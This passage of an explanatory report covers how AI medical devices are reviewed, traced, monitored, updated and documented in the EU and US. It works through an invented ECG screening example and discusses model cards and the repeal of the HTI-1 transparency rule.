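In the EU, a manufacturer first applies to a notified body and signs a contract. The notified body then reviews the file, audits the company, waits for corrections and issues the certificate, according to Frese and Sutch in *Team-NB Feedback on NBOps to date*. Several specialists may read parts of the file at once, so there is no single reading order. It makes sense for a reviewer to start with the intended purpose, since it determines which risks and patients matter, and then follow the risks through to the tests and instructions.

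Team-NB's common reasons for delay are mostly mundane, including missing information, information that reviewers cannot find, an intended purpose that differs between documents, and even long file names. For AI devices, the notified bodies also report poorly labelled data, performance claims that go beyond the training data, and failure to check fairness in every patient group. They also list cases where the manufacturer "cannot explain why the system gives the output". Taken literally, this would rule out most neural networks. Notified bodies do certify neural networks, so they presumably accept a partial explanation.

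For the pacemaker line, a reviewer might ask why 300 traces are enough, who confirmed that those patients had pacemakers, and how the software behaves if a machine does not mark pulses. The manufacturer answers in writing, often with a revised document or a new test.

Certification takes a long time. In Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) of 41 notified bodies, 48% of responses put the average time to a new certificate at 13 to 18 months, and 22% put it higher. The survey also covered how complete files were on arrival. In 2025, only 6% of responses were in the top band (above 75%), although the share in the lowest band (below 25%) had fallen from 57% in 2021 to 23%. The survey does not define these bands clearly, but on any reading, incomplete files are common.

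Notified bodies rarely reject applications. *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices* counts 650 rejections by February 2025, against 28,489 applications. The most common reason, at 39%, was an incomplete application. A poor file usually causes delay instead. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* reports that the manufacturer accounts for 58% of the process time on average, or almost nine months of a 15-month review.

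The EU has set time limits for notified bodies. The final draft of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation laying down certain uniform quality management and procedural requirements* (2026) allows 30 days for the application and contract, 120 for the audit, 90 for the file review and 20 for the decision. The audit and file review normally run in parallel, and the notified body can pause each up to four times while the manufacturer answers questions. Eglovitch (2026), in *European Commission publishes implementing regulation on conformity assessments by notified bodies*, reported the rule's publication in May, and QbD Group gives 25 February 2027 as the start date.

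These limits may not shorten reviews by much. Notified bodies currently account for about six months of a 15-month review, and the new maximum after the contract is 140 days, or four to five months. A manufacturer that takes nine months to answer questions would still wait more than a year. It could at least compare notified bodies, which must publish yearly figures on their timing, as NSF explains.

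The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting time on hold. If reviewers find gaps, they usually send a list of deficiencies within the first 60 days, and the applicant has up to 180 days to respond. These lists are generally confidential, so less is known about common faults in US submissions than in European ones.

The FDA generally does not check a company's compliance with quality-system rules during a 510(k) review, but European notified bodies audit the quality system before they issue a certificate. An FDA reviewer can therefore see that test V-58 has a report without knowing how well the company controls later changes to the software. The FDA's plans for fiscal 2026 included guidance on quality-system information for certain premarket reviews.

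### Working backwards from an incident

Suppose a clinic's screening software reports "Disease X not likely" for a patient, and eight months later a cardiologist finds that the patient has a thick heart wall. The software misses 16% of patients who have Disease X, so this may be an expected miss, or it may be the first sign of a defect.

The manufacturer first needs to know which version the clinic used. Devices carry a unique device identifier (UDI), and the FDA requires a new one for each new version. In the EU, a software change that affects performance needs a new device identifier, while a minor bug fix changes only the part of the UDI that identifies the release. The manufacturer can use the UDI to find the release record, which should list the parameters, the training data and the known bugs. The record might not include local settings, such as an operating point the hospital chose.

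Next, the manufacturer can run the patient's original trace through an archived copy of that version. If the result differs from the one in the patient's record, either the input or the software changed at the clinic. Retraining the model from scratch is harder, because the manufacturer can't repeat the training exactly if it has deleted the data of a patient who withdrew consent.

Tracing a claim back to its evidence is even harder when a model keeps learning after installation, because each hospital could end up with a different version. Notified bodies currently consider such devices certifiable only if the manufacturer keeps them within the range it validated.

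The version alone does not show who else is affected. For that, the manufacturer needs the automatic logs that Article 12 of the AI Act will require. The Medical Device Coordination Group says that these should help manufacturers trace risks, including those caused by bias in the original data. The article does not specify the contents of a medical device's log. For Disease X, a useful entry would contain:

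- the time and the UDI
- the ECG machine and its software version
- the outcome of the quality check
- the score, threshold and message
- a code that only the hospital can link to the patient

Suppose the logs show that the clinic's ECG machine received an update two weeks before the missed case. The manufacturer could search for every trace from machines with the same update. In the study, the software flagged 30% of patients. If it flagged only 12% of 2,000 similar patients after the update, the update probably altered the signal. The hospitals could then contact the 1,760 patients with negative results.

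This works only if the logs still exist. The AI Act generally requires them to be kept for at least six months, so in this example the clinic could already have deleted the entry. The Disease X model card encourages users to report problems within 48 hours of when they occur, which is impossible for a missed case that nobody discovers until months later.

Storage cost is a poor reason to delete logs early. A heart trace takes up about 120 kilobytes at two bytes per number, so 100,000 traces would fit in 12 gigabytes. Privacy is a better reason, but a hospital can keep the traces itself and give the manufacturer only coded entries.

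### Automating the records

Engineers who fill in documents by hand make copying errors. In the FDA's example, the four cells of the results table add up to 25,000, but the printed total is 2,500. The same table contains a confidence limit of "654.1%". A short script could find both mistakes.

Development tools can create many of the records as engineers work. MLflow, for example, can log the settings, code version and results of each training run, and DVC tracks versions of datasets. A company can connect these records to its requirements and block a release if a requirement has no passing test, or if the test report lists a different model version. Team-NB wants the file to include the scripts and logs from automated tests.

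Much of this structure is lost when the company submits the file. BSI, a notified body, recommends one searchable PDF for each part. In a presentation to EU regulators, Team-NB asked for an open-source digital format for technical documentation. With such a format, a reviewer's software could check the links directly.

Scripts have trouble with differences in wording. A language model can link "pacemaker" in one document to the broader term "implanted cardiac device" in another, so it could be useful for finding exclusions that were left out of the instructions. Using one to write the file is riskier, because an invented test result could end up there with a convincing reference number, whereas an engineer can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes. A manufacturer could reduce this risk by letting the model draft explanations but copying every result directly from the test records.

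It should also measure how well the model finds errors. One way is to plant 40 errors in a copy of an old file. If the model finds 36 of them, its detection rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 77% to 96%. Suppose it then checks a 200-line matrix with 1,400 entries, 14 of which are wrong. If it also flags 5% of the correct entries, engineers will have to go through about 69 false alarms to find 12 or 13 real errors. That may still be quicker than checking every entry by hand. Real errors are probably harder to find than planted ones, so the true detection rate is likely to be below 90%.

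### Consistent but wrong

One objection is that a matrix shows only that the documents are consistent with each other. The 15-millimetre definition of Disease X may miss some sick women. If it does, the requirement, the labels, the test and the instructions all contain the same mistake, and a reviewer who checked that line would find nothing wrong. A matrix also has no line for a hazard that nobody thought of. The notified bodies' questionnaire does not remove this problem, because its requirements apply to a company's processes rather than to the product.

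The objection is correct, but an assumption is easier to challenge and fix when it is written down. If cardiologists adopted a lower threshold for women, the manufacturer could use the matrix to find every label, test and instruction that depends on the old definition. Without a matrix, it would have to search the whole file and might miss some.

Besides checking consistency, reviewers could pick five lines from the matrix and ask for the raw outputs behind each test, or give the manufacturer traces it has never seen and compare the results with ultrasound. An afternoon of this would probably reveal more than the same time spent matching identifiers.

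## Monitoring, periodic audits and updates

The Disease X software's sensitivity of 84% was measured in patients examined at five health systems before the product went on sale. Patients, equipment and clinical practice change after that, so the technical file also needs a monitoring plan. The plan states what the manufacturer will measure, at which sites, how often and against which limits, who acts on a bad result, and when the device will be withdrawn from use.

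The model card in the FDA's example describes part of this monitoring. A program installed with the model calculates its performance every six months and e-mails the site's administrator and the manufacturer if the result is "out of the expected range". Every site can also read anonymised reports of successes and failures at other sites. But the card does not define the expected range or explain how the program will get data on which patients had Disease X. The lack of a source for this data is the more serious gap, because nobody can calculate sensitivity from heart traces alone.

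### Watching the inputs

A manufacturer can check a device in use through continuous monitoring and periodic audits. Continuous monitoring tracks the device's inputs and outputs. It doesn't require the patients' true diagnoses, so a computer can do it every day. A periodic audit compares the device's results with the true diagnoses for a set of patients, which is slower and much more expensive.

The FDA's draft suggests continuous monitoring for changes in patient demographics, disease prevalence, input data, and who uses the device and how. It also lists faults in the data pipeline, such as missing values and duplicate records.

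For Disease X, the share of positive results is an easy number to watch. It was 30.4% in the study. At a hospital with similar patients that tests 500 people a month, luck alone will nearly always keep the share within three standard errors:

30.4% ± 3 × √(0.304 × 0.696 / 500) = 30.4% ± 6.2 points

A month with fewer than 24% or more than 37% positive results is therefore worth investigating. In the earlier example, an update to an ECG machine cut positive results to 12%. This check would have caught the drop within a month, well before a cardiologist came across a missed case.

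The same check can miss a real problem. If sensitivity falls from 84% to 74% and specificity stays the same, the share of positive results drops only to 28.4%, well inside the limits. The check can also raise a false alarm. If the hospital starts testing healthier patients and prevalence halves to 10%, the share drops to 23.7%, even though the software still detects 84% of patients with the condition. The FDA accepts that such changes do not always mean harm to patients, so someone has to investigate before drawing conclusions.

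Clinicians cannot be relied on to notice when a device's performance declines. The FDA gives two reasons. Some devices run in highly automated processes that few people look at, and for some predictions, the professional who sees the outcome is not the one who used the device. In the Disease X case, for example, a family doctor reads the device's "not likely" result, and a cardiologist finds the thick heart wall months later.

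### Why true outcomes are hard to get

The outcomes needed to check a program's predictions often arrive late. An ultrasound takes a few weeks to arrange, but checking a program that predicts heart failure within five years requires five years of follow-up, and its maker may have replaced it by then.

Hospitals never learn many patients' true diagnoses, because doctors mostly scan the patients whom the software flags. Statisticians call the resulting error verification bias. For example, a hospital might test 500 people, 100 of whom have Disease X. If the software flags 84 of them and 68 healthy people, and the hospital scans only those 152, its records will contain 84 sick patients, all of them flagged. The software's sensitivity will appear to be 100%, although it is really 84%. If the true sensitivity fell to 74%, the records would contain 74 sick patients and the apparent sensitivity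 would still be 100%.

The hospital can correct this bias by also scanning a random sample of patients with negative results. If it scanned a quarter of the 348 negatives, it would expect to find 4 of the 16 missed cases and could multiply by four to estimate the total. The margin of error would be wide, because the sample could easily include 2 or 6 missed cases instead, which would put the estimated sensitivity at 91% or 78%.

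The device can also change the outcome it predicts. Imagine that a sepsis model correctly warns of 100 cases, doctors give antibiotics early, and 30 of those patients never develop sepsis. Those 30 alerts will look like false alarms in the records, so the model will seem less accurate than it is. If its maker retrained it on these records, it would learn to classify similar patients as safe. Withholding alerts from a random group of patients would solve the problem, but few hospitals would agree to that once staff rely on the alerts. A less rigorous but more realistic option is to have reviewers judge from the notes whether each patient was heading for sepsis. The problem is largely absent for Disease X, since a heart wall does not get much thinner in the weeks before a scan.

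### How large an audit has to be

Before sizing an audit, the manufacturer has to decide how large a fall it wants to detect. For Disease X, a fall from 84% to 74% is a sensible choice, because 74% is just below the original study's goal of 75%. The number of confirmed cases needed is roughly

n = [(z₁ × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one. Setting z₁ to 1.645 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm in a one-sided test, which looks only for a fall. Setting z₂ to 0.842 gives an 80% chance (the test's power) of noticing a real fall of this size. So

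n = [(1.645 × 0.367 + 0.842 × 0.439) / 0.10]² ≈ 95

These 95 patients all have Disease X, so at 20% prevalence the audit needs ultrasounds of about 475 patients, regardless of the software's results. The audit would indicate a fall in sensitivity if the software had detected 73 or fewer of the 95.

| Sensitivity falls from 84% to | Confirmed cases needed | Patients to examine at 20% prevalence | Patients to examine at 5% prevalence |
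|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 358 | 1,790 | 7,160 |
| 74% | 95 | 475 | 1,900 |
| 64% | 26 | 130 | 520 |

A small hospital might fully examine 100 patients in six months and find 20 cases. The software would have to miss at least 7 of them for the shortfall to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If its true sensitivity had fallen ten points to 74%, it would miss that many only about a quarter of the time. The six-monthly calculation on the model card would therefore usually fail to detect a fall of that size at this hospital, though it would very probably detect a collapse to 50%. At 20 cases every six months, collecting 95 cases would take almost two and a half years.

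Small hospitals can pool their results. If 20 of them each examined 25 randomly chosen patients every six months, together they would have about 100 cases each time. Pooling also reduces false alarms. A hospital that audits alone twice a year for five years has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and administrators who get several will stop reading the alerts. But a pooled figure can hide a local failure. If sensitivity at one of the 20 hospitals dropped to 44%, the pooled figure would fall by only two points. The best arrangement is probably a pooled audit to detect slow, general decline plus continuous monitoring at each site to detect local faults.

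Clinics without an ultrasound machine gain the most from the Disease X software but are the least able to audit it. The manufacturer could send someone with a portable scanner for a week each year. That would cost money, but without these visits nobody would know how well the product works in the setting where, according to its model card, it offers its main benefit.

### From a warning to a withdrawal

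The table outlines a monitoring plan for Disease X. All the entries are invented, and the audit limits assume that the audit finds exactly 95 sick patients.

| Measure | Where and how often | Limit | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces that fail the quality check | Each site, daily | Above 5% for three days running | The hospital's ECG lead checks the machines and electrodes |
| Share of positive results | Each site and machine model, monthly | More than three standard errors from the usual share | The manufacturer's engineers compare recent traces with older ones |
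| Sensitivity against ultrasound | All sites pooled, every six months | 73 or fewer of 95 cases found | The manufacturer's medical officer investigates and informs every site within 10 days |
| Sensitivity against ultrasound | Same audit | 62 or fewer of 95 cases found | The manufacturer tells every site to stop using the software |

At 62 cases, even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 75%, so the software has almost certainly fallen short of its original goal. This rule is lenient, since software with a true sensitivity of 70% would trigger it only about one time in five. A stricter limit would stop more bad versions but also more good ones, and at a clinic with no other test, software that finds 70% of cases is still better than nothing. The manufacturer should explain its choice of limit in the file, as it does for the operating point.

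A hospital should also be able to stop using a device on its own. Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient safety nonprofit ECRI, told a conference in November 2026 that health systems should settle "Who has the authority?" before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) divides this authority into the powers to override the device on the spot, suspend it across a unit, and decide that it is safe to restart. The third is easy to overlook, but without it a hospital might switch the software back on after the manufacturer fixes a fault without checking that the fix works there.

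### What drift looks like in hospitals

The arrival of Covid-19 produced one of the clearest recorded shifts in a deployed model's output. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues counted alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model at 24 American hospitals in 2020. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Some of the extra alerts may well have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker, but a count of alerts cannot show how many. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off that April because too many were spurious.

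Differences between hospitals are easy to mistake for drift. Validations of the first Epic sepsis model gave very different results, but they covered different places and used different methods. To measure drift, researchers have to follow the same version at the same site, with the same definition of the disease and the same way of counting. Otherwise, a change in how a hospital codes sepsis can look like a decline in the model's performance.

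In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA notes that makers test many AI devices mainly on past records or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device behaves as conditions change. The agency asks specifically for monitoring methods that clinics already use at scale, which suggests that it knew of few.

### What the law requires

EU device law requires manufacturers to write a periodic safety update report in addition to the surveillance plan in Annex III. The report is due at least every two years for class IIa devices and every year for classes IIb and III. From August 2028, the AI Act will also require a monitoring plan for high-risk systems. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group's joint guidance (MDCG, 2025), this monitoring should be proportionate to the system's risks and use data from hospitals and other sources. Manufacturers also need a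 way to detect bias that appears only after release, partly through the system's logs.

Neither law specifies how many patients' results to compare with true diagnoses, or how often. A plan based mostly on complaints would be weak for a screening device, even if it looked thorough, because a patient with a false negative doesn't know there is anything to complain about.

The FDA says that American manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance as part of their quality system. However, it generally does not require the plan in a 510(k) submission unless monitoring is a special control for that type of device. A manufacturer that relies on monitoring to control a risk should include the plan in its submission, whichever route it takes. Since most AI devices go through the 510(k) route, many can reach hospitals without an FDA reviewer having read their monitoring plans.

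The FDA published its request for comment on 30 September 2025 (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). The agency asked what people measure, where they get the data, how they divide the work between experts and automatic checks, and what triggers a closer look. The document proposed no policy, and comments closed on 1 December.

The American Hospital Association replied on the last day, on behalf of nearly 5,000 hospitals and other healthcare organisations (AHA, 2025). According to the trade magazine 24x7, it asked the agency to concentrate on higher-risk devices, fit new requirements into existing rules and address the shortage of money and equipment, especially at rural hospitals and those that treat many poor patients. Hospitals have an interest in asking for less work, but the limits of small audits support their point about limited resources. Requiring each hospital to measure sensitivity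 every six months would create a lot of paperwork for estimates too imprecise to be very informative.

Several other efforts have started since:

- The Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, is adding a feature to its registry of model cards through which health systems can share results on agreed measures, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags*.
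- The FDA's August 2026 paper on generative AI describes several approaches to monitoring in proportion to risk.
- ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that it had won an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in practice.

According to Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, the project under the ECRI contract will analyse 12 months of data from participating hospitals and post the results on public dashboards. It is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so useful results are unlikely before 2028. Hospitals that volunteer may also be better equipped than most, in which case the dashboards could show AI devices performing better than they do in most hospitals.

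Ideas for monitoring generative AI go further. *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), by the regulatory specialist Adrienne Lenz, lists repeated benchmark tests and clinicians' review of a sample of answers among the possible methods. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz points out that some of this may need new legal powers, and that the agency has been reluctant to make this trade in the past even though its guidance allows it. That reluctance is understandable, because the trade protects patients only if monitoring can detect problems quickly, and finding a rare but dangerous answer could require reviewing thousands of cases.

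### Predetermined change control plans

When monitoring shows that a model's performance has declined, the obvious remedy is to retrain it, but this creates a new version that may need a new application. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that fewer than 100 AI devices had FDA authorisation in 2018. There are now so many that reviewing every update would take a lot of work, and the delay could leave patients with the worse version.

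A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get future changes approved together with the device. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019 and first issued final guidance in December 2024. The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), covers the 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval routes. It recommends that a plan have three parts, shown here with invented entries for Disease X.

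| Part | What it contains | Disease X entry |
|---|---|---|
| Description of changes | The specific modifications the maker plans | Retrain on new patients; add a fifth ECG machine |
| Method | How the maker will develop, test and release each change | 500 new sick patients from sites that supplied no training data; same goals as the first study; no more than 3 points below version 1.0.1 on any machine |
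| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes | The software may improve on the new machine but get worse on an old one, so the maker tests all five before release |

The manufacturer can release a retrained version without a new application if it passes; otherwise, the old version stays in use. Changes outside the plan, such as offering the software for children or calling its result a diagnosis, go through the normal application process.

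Each updated version should be compared with the version the FDA originally authorised. If the maker instead compared each version only with the previous one and allowed sensitivity to fall by 3 percentage points each time, five updates could take it from 84% to 69% without breaking the rule. Requiring every version to meet the original study goals prevents most of this decline.

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, has such a plan. It analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo pathway in 2024. The first version uses only the scan, while the second adds the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, a measure of how much air the lungs can move. If those values are missing, the software uses the first version.

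*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions of the system on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The research team included IMVARIA staff. The plan had specified in advance that the new version could be no more than 10 percentage points worse.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
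|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed easily, since even the lower ends of the intervals are well above −10. It is less clear whether version 2 is better, because it found 37 of the 83 patients and the earlier version found 34, a difference that could be due to chance. In patients whose lung capacity was still good, both versions found only about 12% of cases, so the update did not help with early disease, which is the hardest to detect.

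Testing both versions on the same patients gives a precise comparison because differences between patients cancel out. But hospitals and trials collected these records between 2005 and 2018, so the test cannot show how either version performs on today's scanners. Also, if the company uses the same 300 patients to approve versions 3 and 4, their records gradually become tuning data. A better plan would keep some of the old patients for comparison and add new ones each time.

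Retraining a device on data from its own use can reinforce its errors. If hospitals give ultrasounds only to the patients the Disease X software flags, the records will list the patients it missed as healthy. A model retrained on those records would learn to repeat the mistakes, and a test on records with the same flaw would count them as correct answers. The plan's method should therefore require an ultrasound for every patient in the new data, or at least for a random sample of those with negative results.

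### Planned changes in Europe

European manufacturers have less freedom to update their models. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that an update may count as a significant change and trigger a new assessment, and that the cost often leads companies to sell a model that never changes. Such a model can become less accurate as patients and clinical practice change.

The AI Act has a counterpart to the American plan. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment, but not if the manufacturer defined the change in advance and documented it in the Annex IV file at the first assessment. According to *The proposed reform*, the revision of the device rules now before Parliament would also introduce change control plans. The paper warns that these plans help only with changes a company can foresee, and that changes to the most innovative devices are often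 difficult to foresee.

Until that revision passes, the two laws do not fully align. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the device rules, and that the AI Act does not specify how precisely companies must describe future changes. One notified body might accept "We will retrain the model on new data", while another might ask for the number of patients and the pass mark. The joint guidance from MDCG does not settle this. It mentions predetermined changes only for systems that keep learning after release, and says international regulators are drafting guidance that will probably be the basis for a European version. In the meantime, a company that sells in both the US and the EU could write its plan under the FDA's three headings, since a notified body is unlikely to object to extra detail.

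## What hospitals and clinicians need from the documentation

A hospital considering buying the Disease X software has to decide whether it will work for the hospital's patients, whom to test, which operating point to use, how to train staff and who will monitor the results. The hospital has the public summary, the instructions for use and whatever the sales team provides. The FDA or the notified body saw more, but neither was assessing whether the software suits a particular hospital.

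### What each decision requires

| Decision | Facts the hospital needs | Where an American hospital can find them for Disease X |
|---|---|---|
| Buy or not | Accuracy in similar patients, compatible machines, results when doctors use the software | Public summary, except that nobody has studied doctors using it |
| Which patients | Exclusions, subgroup results, disease rate in the study | Public summary |
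| Operating point | Sensitivity and specificity at several thresholds | Only from the manufacturer |
| Training | Meaning of each message, mistakes users made in testing | Messages in the public summary, mistakes only from the manufacturer |
| Monitoring | Usual share of positive results and rejected traces, limits for action | Share of positives in the public summary, the rest only from the manufacturer |

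The lack of results at other thresholds matters most where ultrasound is scarce. Suppose a clinic tests 500 people a month, 5% of whom have Disease X, and has 60 ultrasound appointments. The software would flag about 102 people, 21 of whom have the disease. To flag only 60 people and still include those 21, it would need a specificity of about 92% instead of 83%. Raising the threshold would reduce the number flagged but miss some of the 21, and the clinic cannot work out how many because the public documents give results at only one threshold.

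If the threshold is fixed, the clinic can still choose whom to test. With 60 appointments, it could test about 295 people at a disease rate of 5% and find 12 cases. If it tested only people at higher risk, 15% of whom had the disease, it could test about 222 and find 28. This assumes the software is equally accurate in both groups, which the clinic would have to check.

The technical file already contains much of the information the buyer lacks. The manufacturer should have the results at other thresholds, the share of traces that failed the quality check, the list of bugs it knew about at release and the report on how clinicians coped with the messages. It could share these under a confidentiality agreement. A large hospital group can make that a condition of purchase, but a rural clinic probably can't, so it depends much more on the short public formats.

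### Model cards and labels

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), after people discovered bias in several commercial AI products that were already on sale. They mainly wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, and for combinations of groups, such as older women. The format suits any kind of model, so it has no section for instructions on clinical use.

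The Model Facts label, which Sendak, Gao and colleagues at Duke University published in 2020, resembles the leaflet in a box of medicine. It gives the model's purpose, target patients, accuracy, directions for use and warnings on one page. Duke's example was a sepsis model that the hospital had built for itself. *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI), is an updated template that anyone may adapt.

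The FDA's example card, from the draft guidance of January 2025, covers more of the product's life, including local testing, monitoring and updates. The FDA does not require a card, and says its example should not be treated as a template. It based the order and layout on research with users, and reports that readers find a digital card easier to digest if they can expand one section at a time. The public summary is a PDF, so readers can't expand sections of the card in it.

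The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), the industry group that runs a registry of model cards, wrote its own format and released a first draft in November 2024 (CHAI, 2024). The current version, CHAI's *Applied Model Card*, is an interactive form, and anyone can read the completed cards in the registry. The *Applied Model Card Template* groups results under usefulness, fairness and safety. For each group, the developer has to give the goal, result, interpretation, a description of the test data and a justification of the method.

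The CHAI card's entry for the goal is an improvement on the FDA's card, which shows that the Disease X software found 84% of sick patients but not that the manufacturer would have accepted a lower limit of 75%. But the developer chooses the measures and writes the interpretation, so two competing products can have complete CHAI cards with no measures in common.

### What the Disease X card leaves out

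The completed FDA card would fill about three printed pages. It lists the software version, the users, the patients the study excluded and four measures of accuracy with their confidence intervals. For some questions a hospital might have, the table shows what information the card contains and whether the rest of the public summary helps.

| Question | Model card | Rest of the summary |
|---|---|---|
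| What counts as Disease X? | Ultrasound within 30 days, but no measurement | Heart wall at least 15 mm thick |
| What will the clinician see? | Not given | Three possible messages |
| How accurate is it by race, age, machine and site? | Only a caution about patients under 40 | Sensitivity and positive predictive value for each |
| What result did the manufacturer aim for? | Not given | Both goals |
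| What is the threshold? | Not given | Not given |
| How many traces does it reject? | Not given | Not given |
| Would a second trace give the same answer? | Not given | Not given |
| What computers does it need? | Heading with nothing under it | Not given |

The second-last question is about repeatability, which is on the FDA's list of suggested fields. The heading on software quality is also blank.

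The card gives the disease rate in the development data but not in the test, and a hospital needs the test figure to interpret the positive predictive value (PPV). It can recover it from the other numbers:

odds of disease in the study = PPV / (1 − PPV) × (1 − specificity) / sensitivity

The odds of disease are (0.553 / 0.447) × (0.17 / 0.84), or about 0.25. That is one sick patient for every four healthy ones, a prevalence of 20%. Few buyers will do this calculation, and one more line on the card stating the prevalence would make it unnecessary.

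A buyer should therefore treat the card as an introduction and read the whole summary before deciding. FDA-authorised devices have such a summary, but many predictive tools in American hospitals do not.

### The rise and fall of the HTI-1 rule

Some AI tools, such as sepsis alerts and readmission risk scores, come inside the hospital's electronic record software, and many of them fall outside the FDA's device review. In December 2023 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the US health department that certifies record software, finalised a rule, HTI-1, that covered these tools. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. Becker's Hospital Review reported that ONC-certified developers support care at more than 96% of hospitals.

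From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to make 31 "source attributes" available to its users. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these covered who built and who funded the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data, validation, performance and maintenance plans. Developers also had to apply risk management to such tools. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) has a separate list for tools that apply published evidence, starting with a citation of the research or guideline.

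The rule covered only tools that the record vendor supplied, so it would not have applied to the Disease X software if a hospital bought it directly from the maker. It set no minimum performance, and a vendor that had never tested a tool at an outside hospital could say so and still comply. Vendors had to make the information available only to a limited set of identified users, Healthcare Dive reported, which left out patients and most researchers.

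ONC proposed to abolish the model card requirement in December 2025, less than a year after it took effect, in a deregulation package called HTI-5. The agency's summary, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, listed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria for removal and seven for revision, and one of the revisions would "fully remove" the model card. The final rule of 26 October 2026 removed only 14 criteria and revised seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) described the rule as significantly scaled back. The final rule still removed the model card, along with the risk management duty. Both end on 28 December 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic.

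According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare. The law firm Reed Smith adds that the proposal cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's wish to deregulate AI. ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), argues that without this work developers will have more time for what hospitals need, and that more competitors will enter the market. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, broadly welcomed the rule but did not single out the model card. Epic, Amazon and Google had opposed HTI-1 when it was a draft.

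A large majority of the public comments on the subject opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the cards were mainly for a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams, who read them before a tool goes live. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the card to a nutrition label. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) argued that the government was weakening oversight just as evidence of errors in clinical AI was growing.

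The commenters seem right about the readers. A purchasing committee may need to read a card only once, so how often doctors open it on a ward is a poor measure of its value to the committee. The cost argument is hard to assess because the estimated saving of $1.55 billion covers all of HTI-5. But none of this shows that a card ever changed a purchase or prevented harm, which is a gap in the defenders' case. The rule will have lasted less than two years, which may be too short a time to find out.

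Hospitals can still ask for the 31 attributes in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic advises, and ask again with each update. Contracts should include the question about who paid for the tool. In WISeR, a Medicare pilot that uses AI to screen treatment requests in six states, vendors earn part of their fee from savings on denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests and human review raised the total to 84%, so reviewers approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. WISeR's AI is an insurance tool, not a medical device, but a hospital would want to know about a similar incentive in any software it buys.

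Vendors may also fill in fewer voluntary cards. CHAI presented its card partly as a way to meet the HTI-1 criteria, and that reason will no longer apply from the end of December.

### Do clinicians use this information?

Few studies seem to have tested a finished label on clinicians at work, so most of the evidence is indirect. For *"Hello AI"*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after they used a model for diagnosing prostate cancer. At the start, the pathologists wanted to know what the model had been built to do and its general strengths and weaknesses. They also wanted to know its "point of view", such as whether it tended to call borderline cases more or less severe, as they would with a new colleague. A good label could include most of this, but people who ask for information in an interview may not read it on a busy day.

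A larger experiment gives less reason for optimism. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed correctly 73.0% of the time. A standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 when they also saw an explanation. Deliberately biased models, such as one that favoured pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, but the difference between those two figures could be due to chance.

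The explanations in that study were highlighted areas on X-rays, so the result does not directly apply to a label with a plain warning. But it suggests that a hospital should not rely on extra on-screen information to help doctors spot a bad output. Where possible, the hospital should build the software's limitations into the set-up, for example by not sending it traces from patients whose records mention a pacemaker.

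When only clinicians can act on a limitation, a hospital could test the card by showing it to ten of them and asking what they would do after a negative result in a patient with symptoms. If two or three would send the patient home, the wording or the training needs work. Ten correct answers would be encouraging, but as many as a quarter of the hospital's clinicians could still get it wrong.

### What hospitals have to do by law

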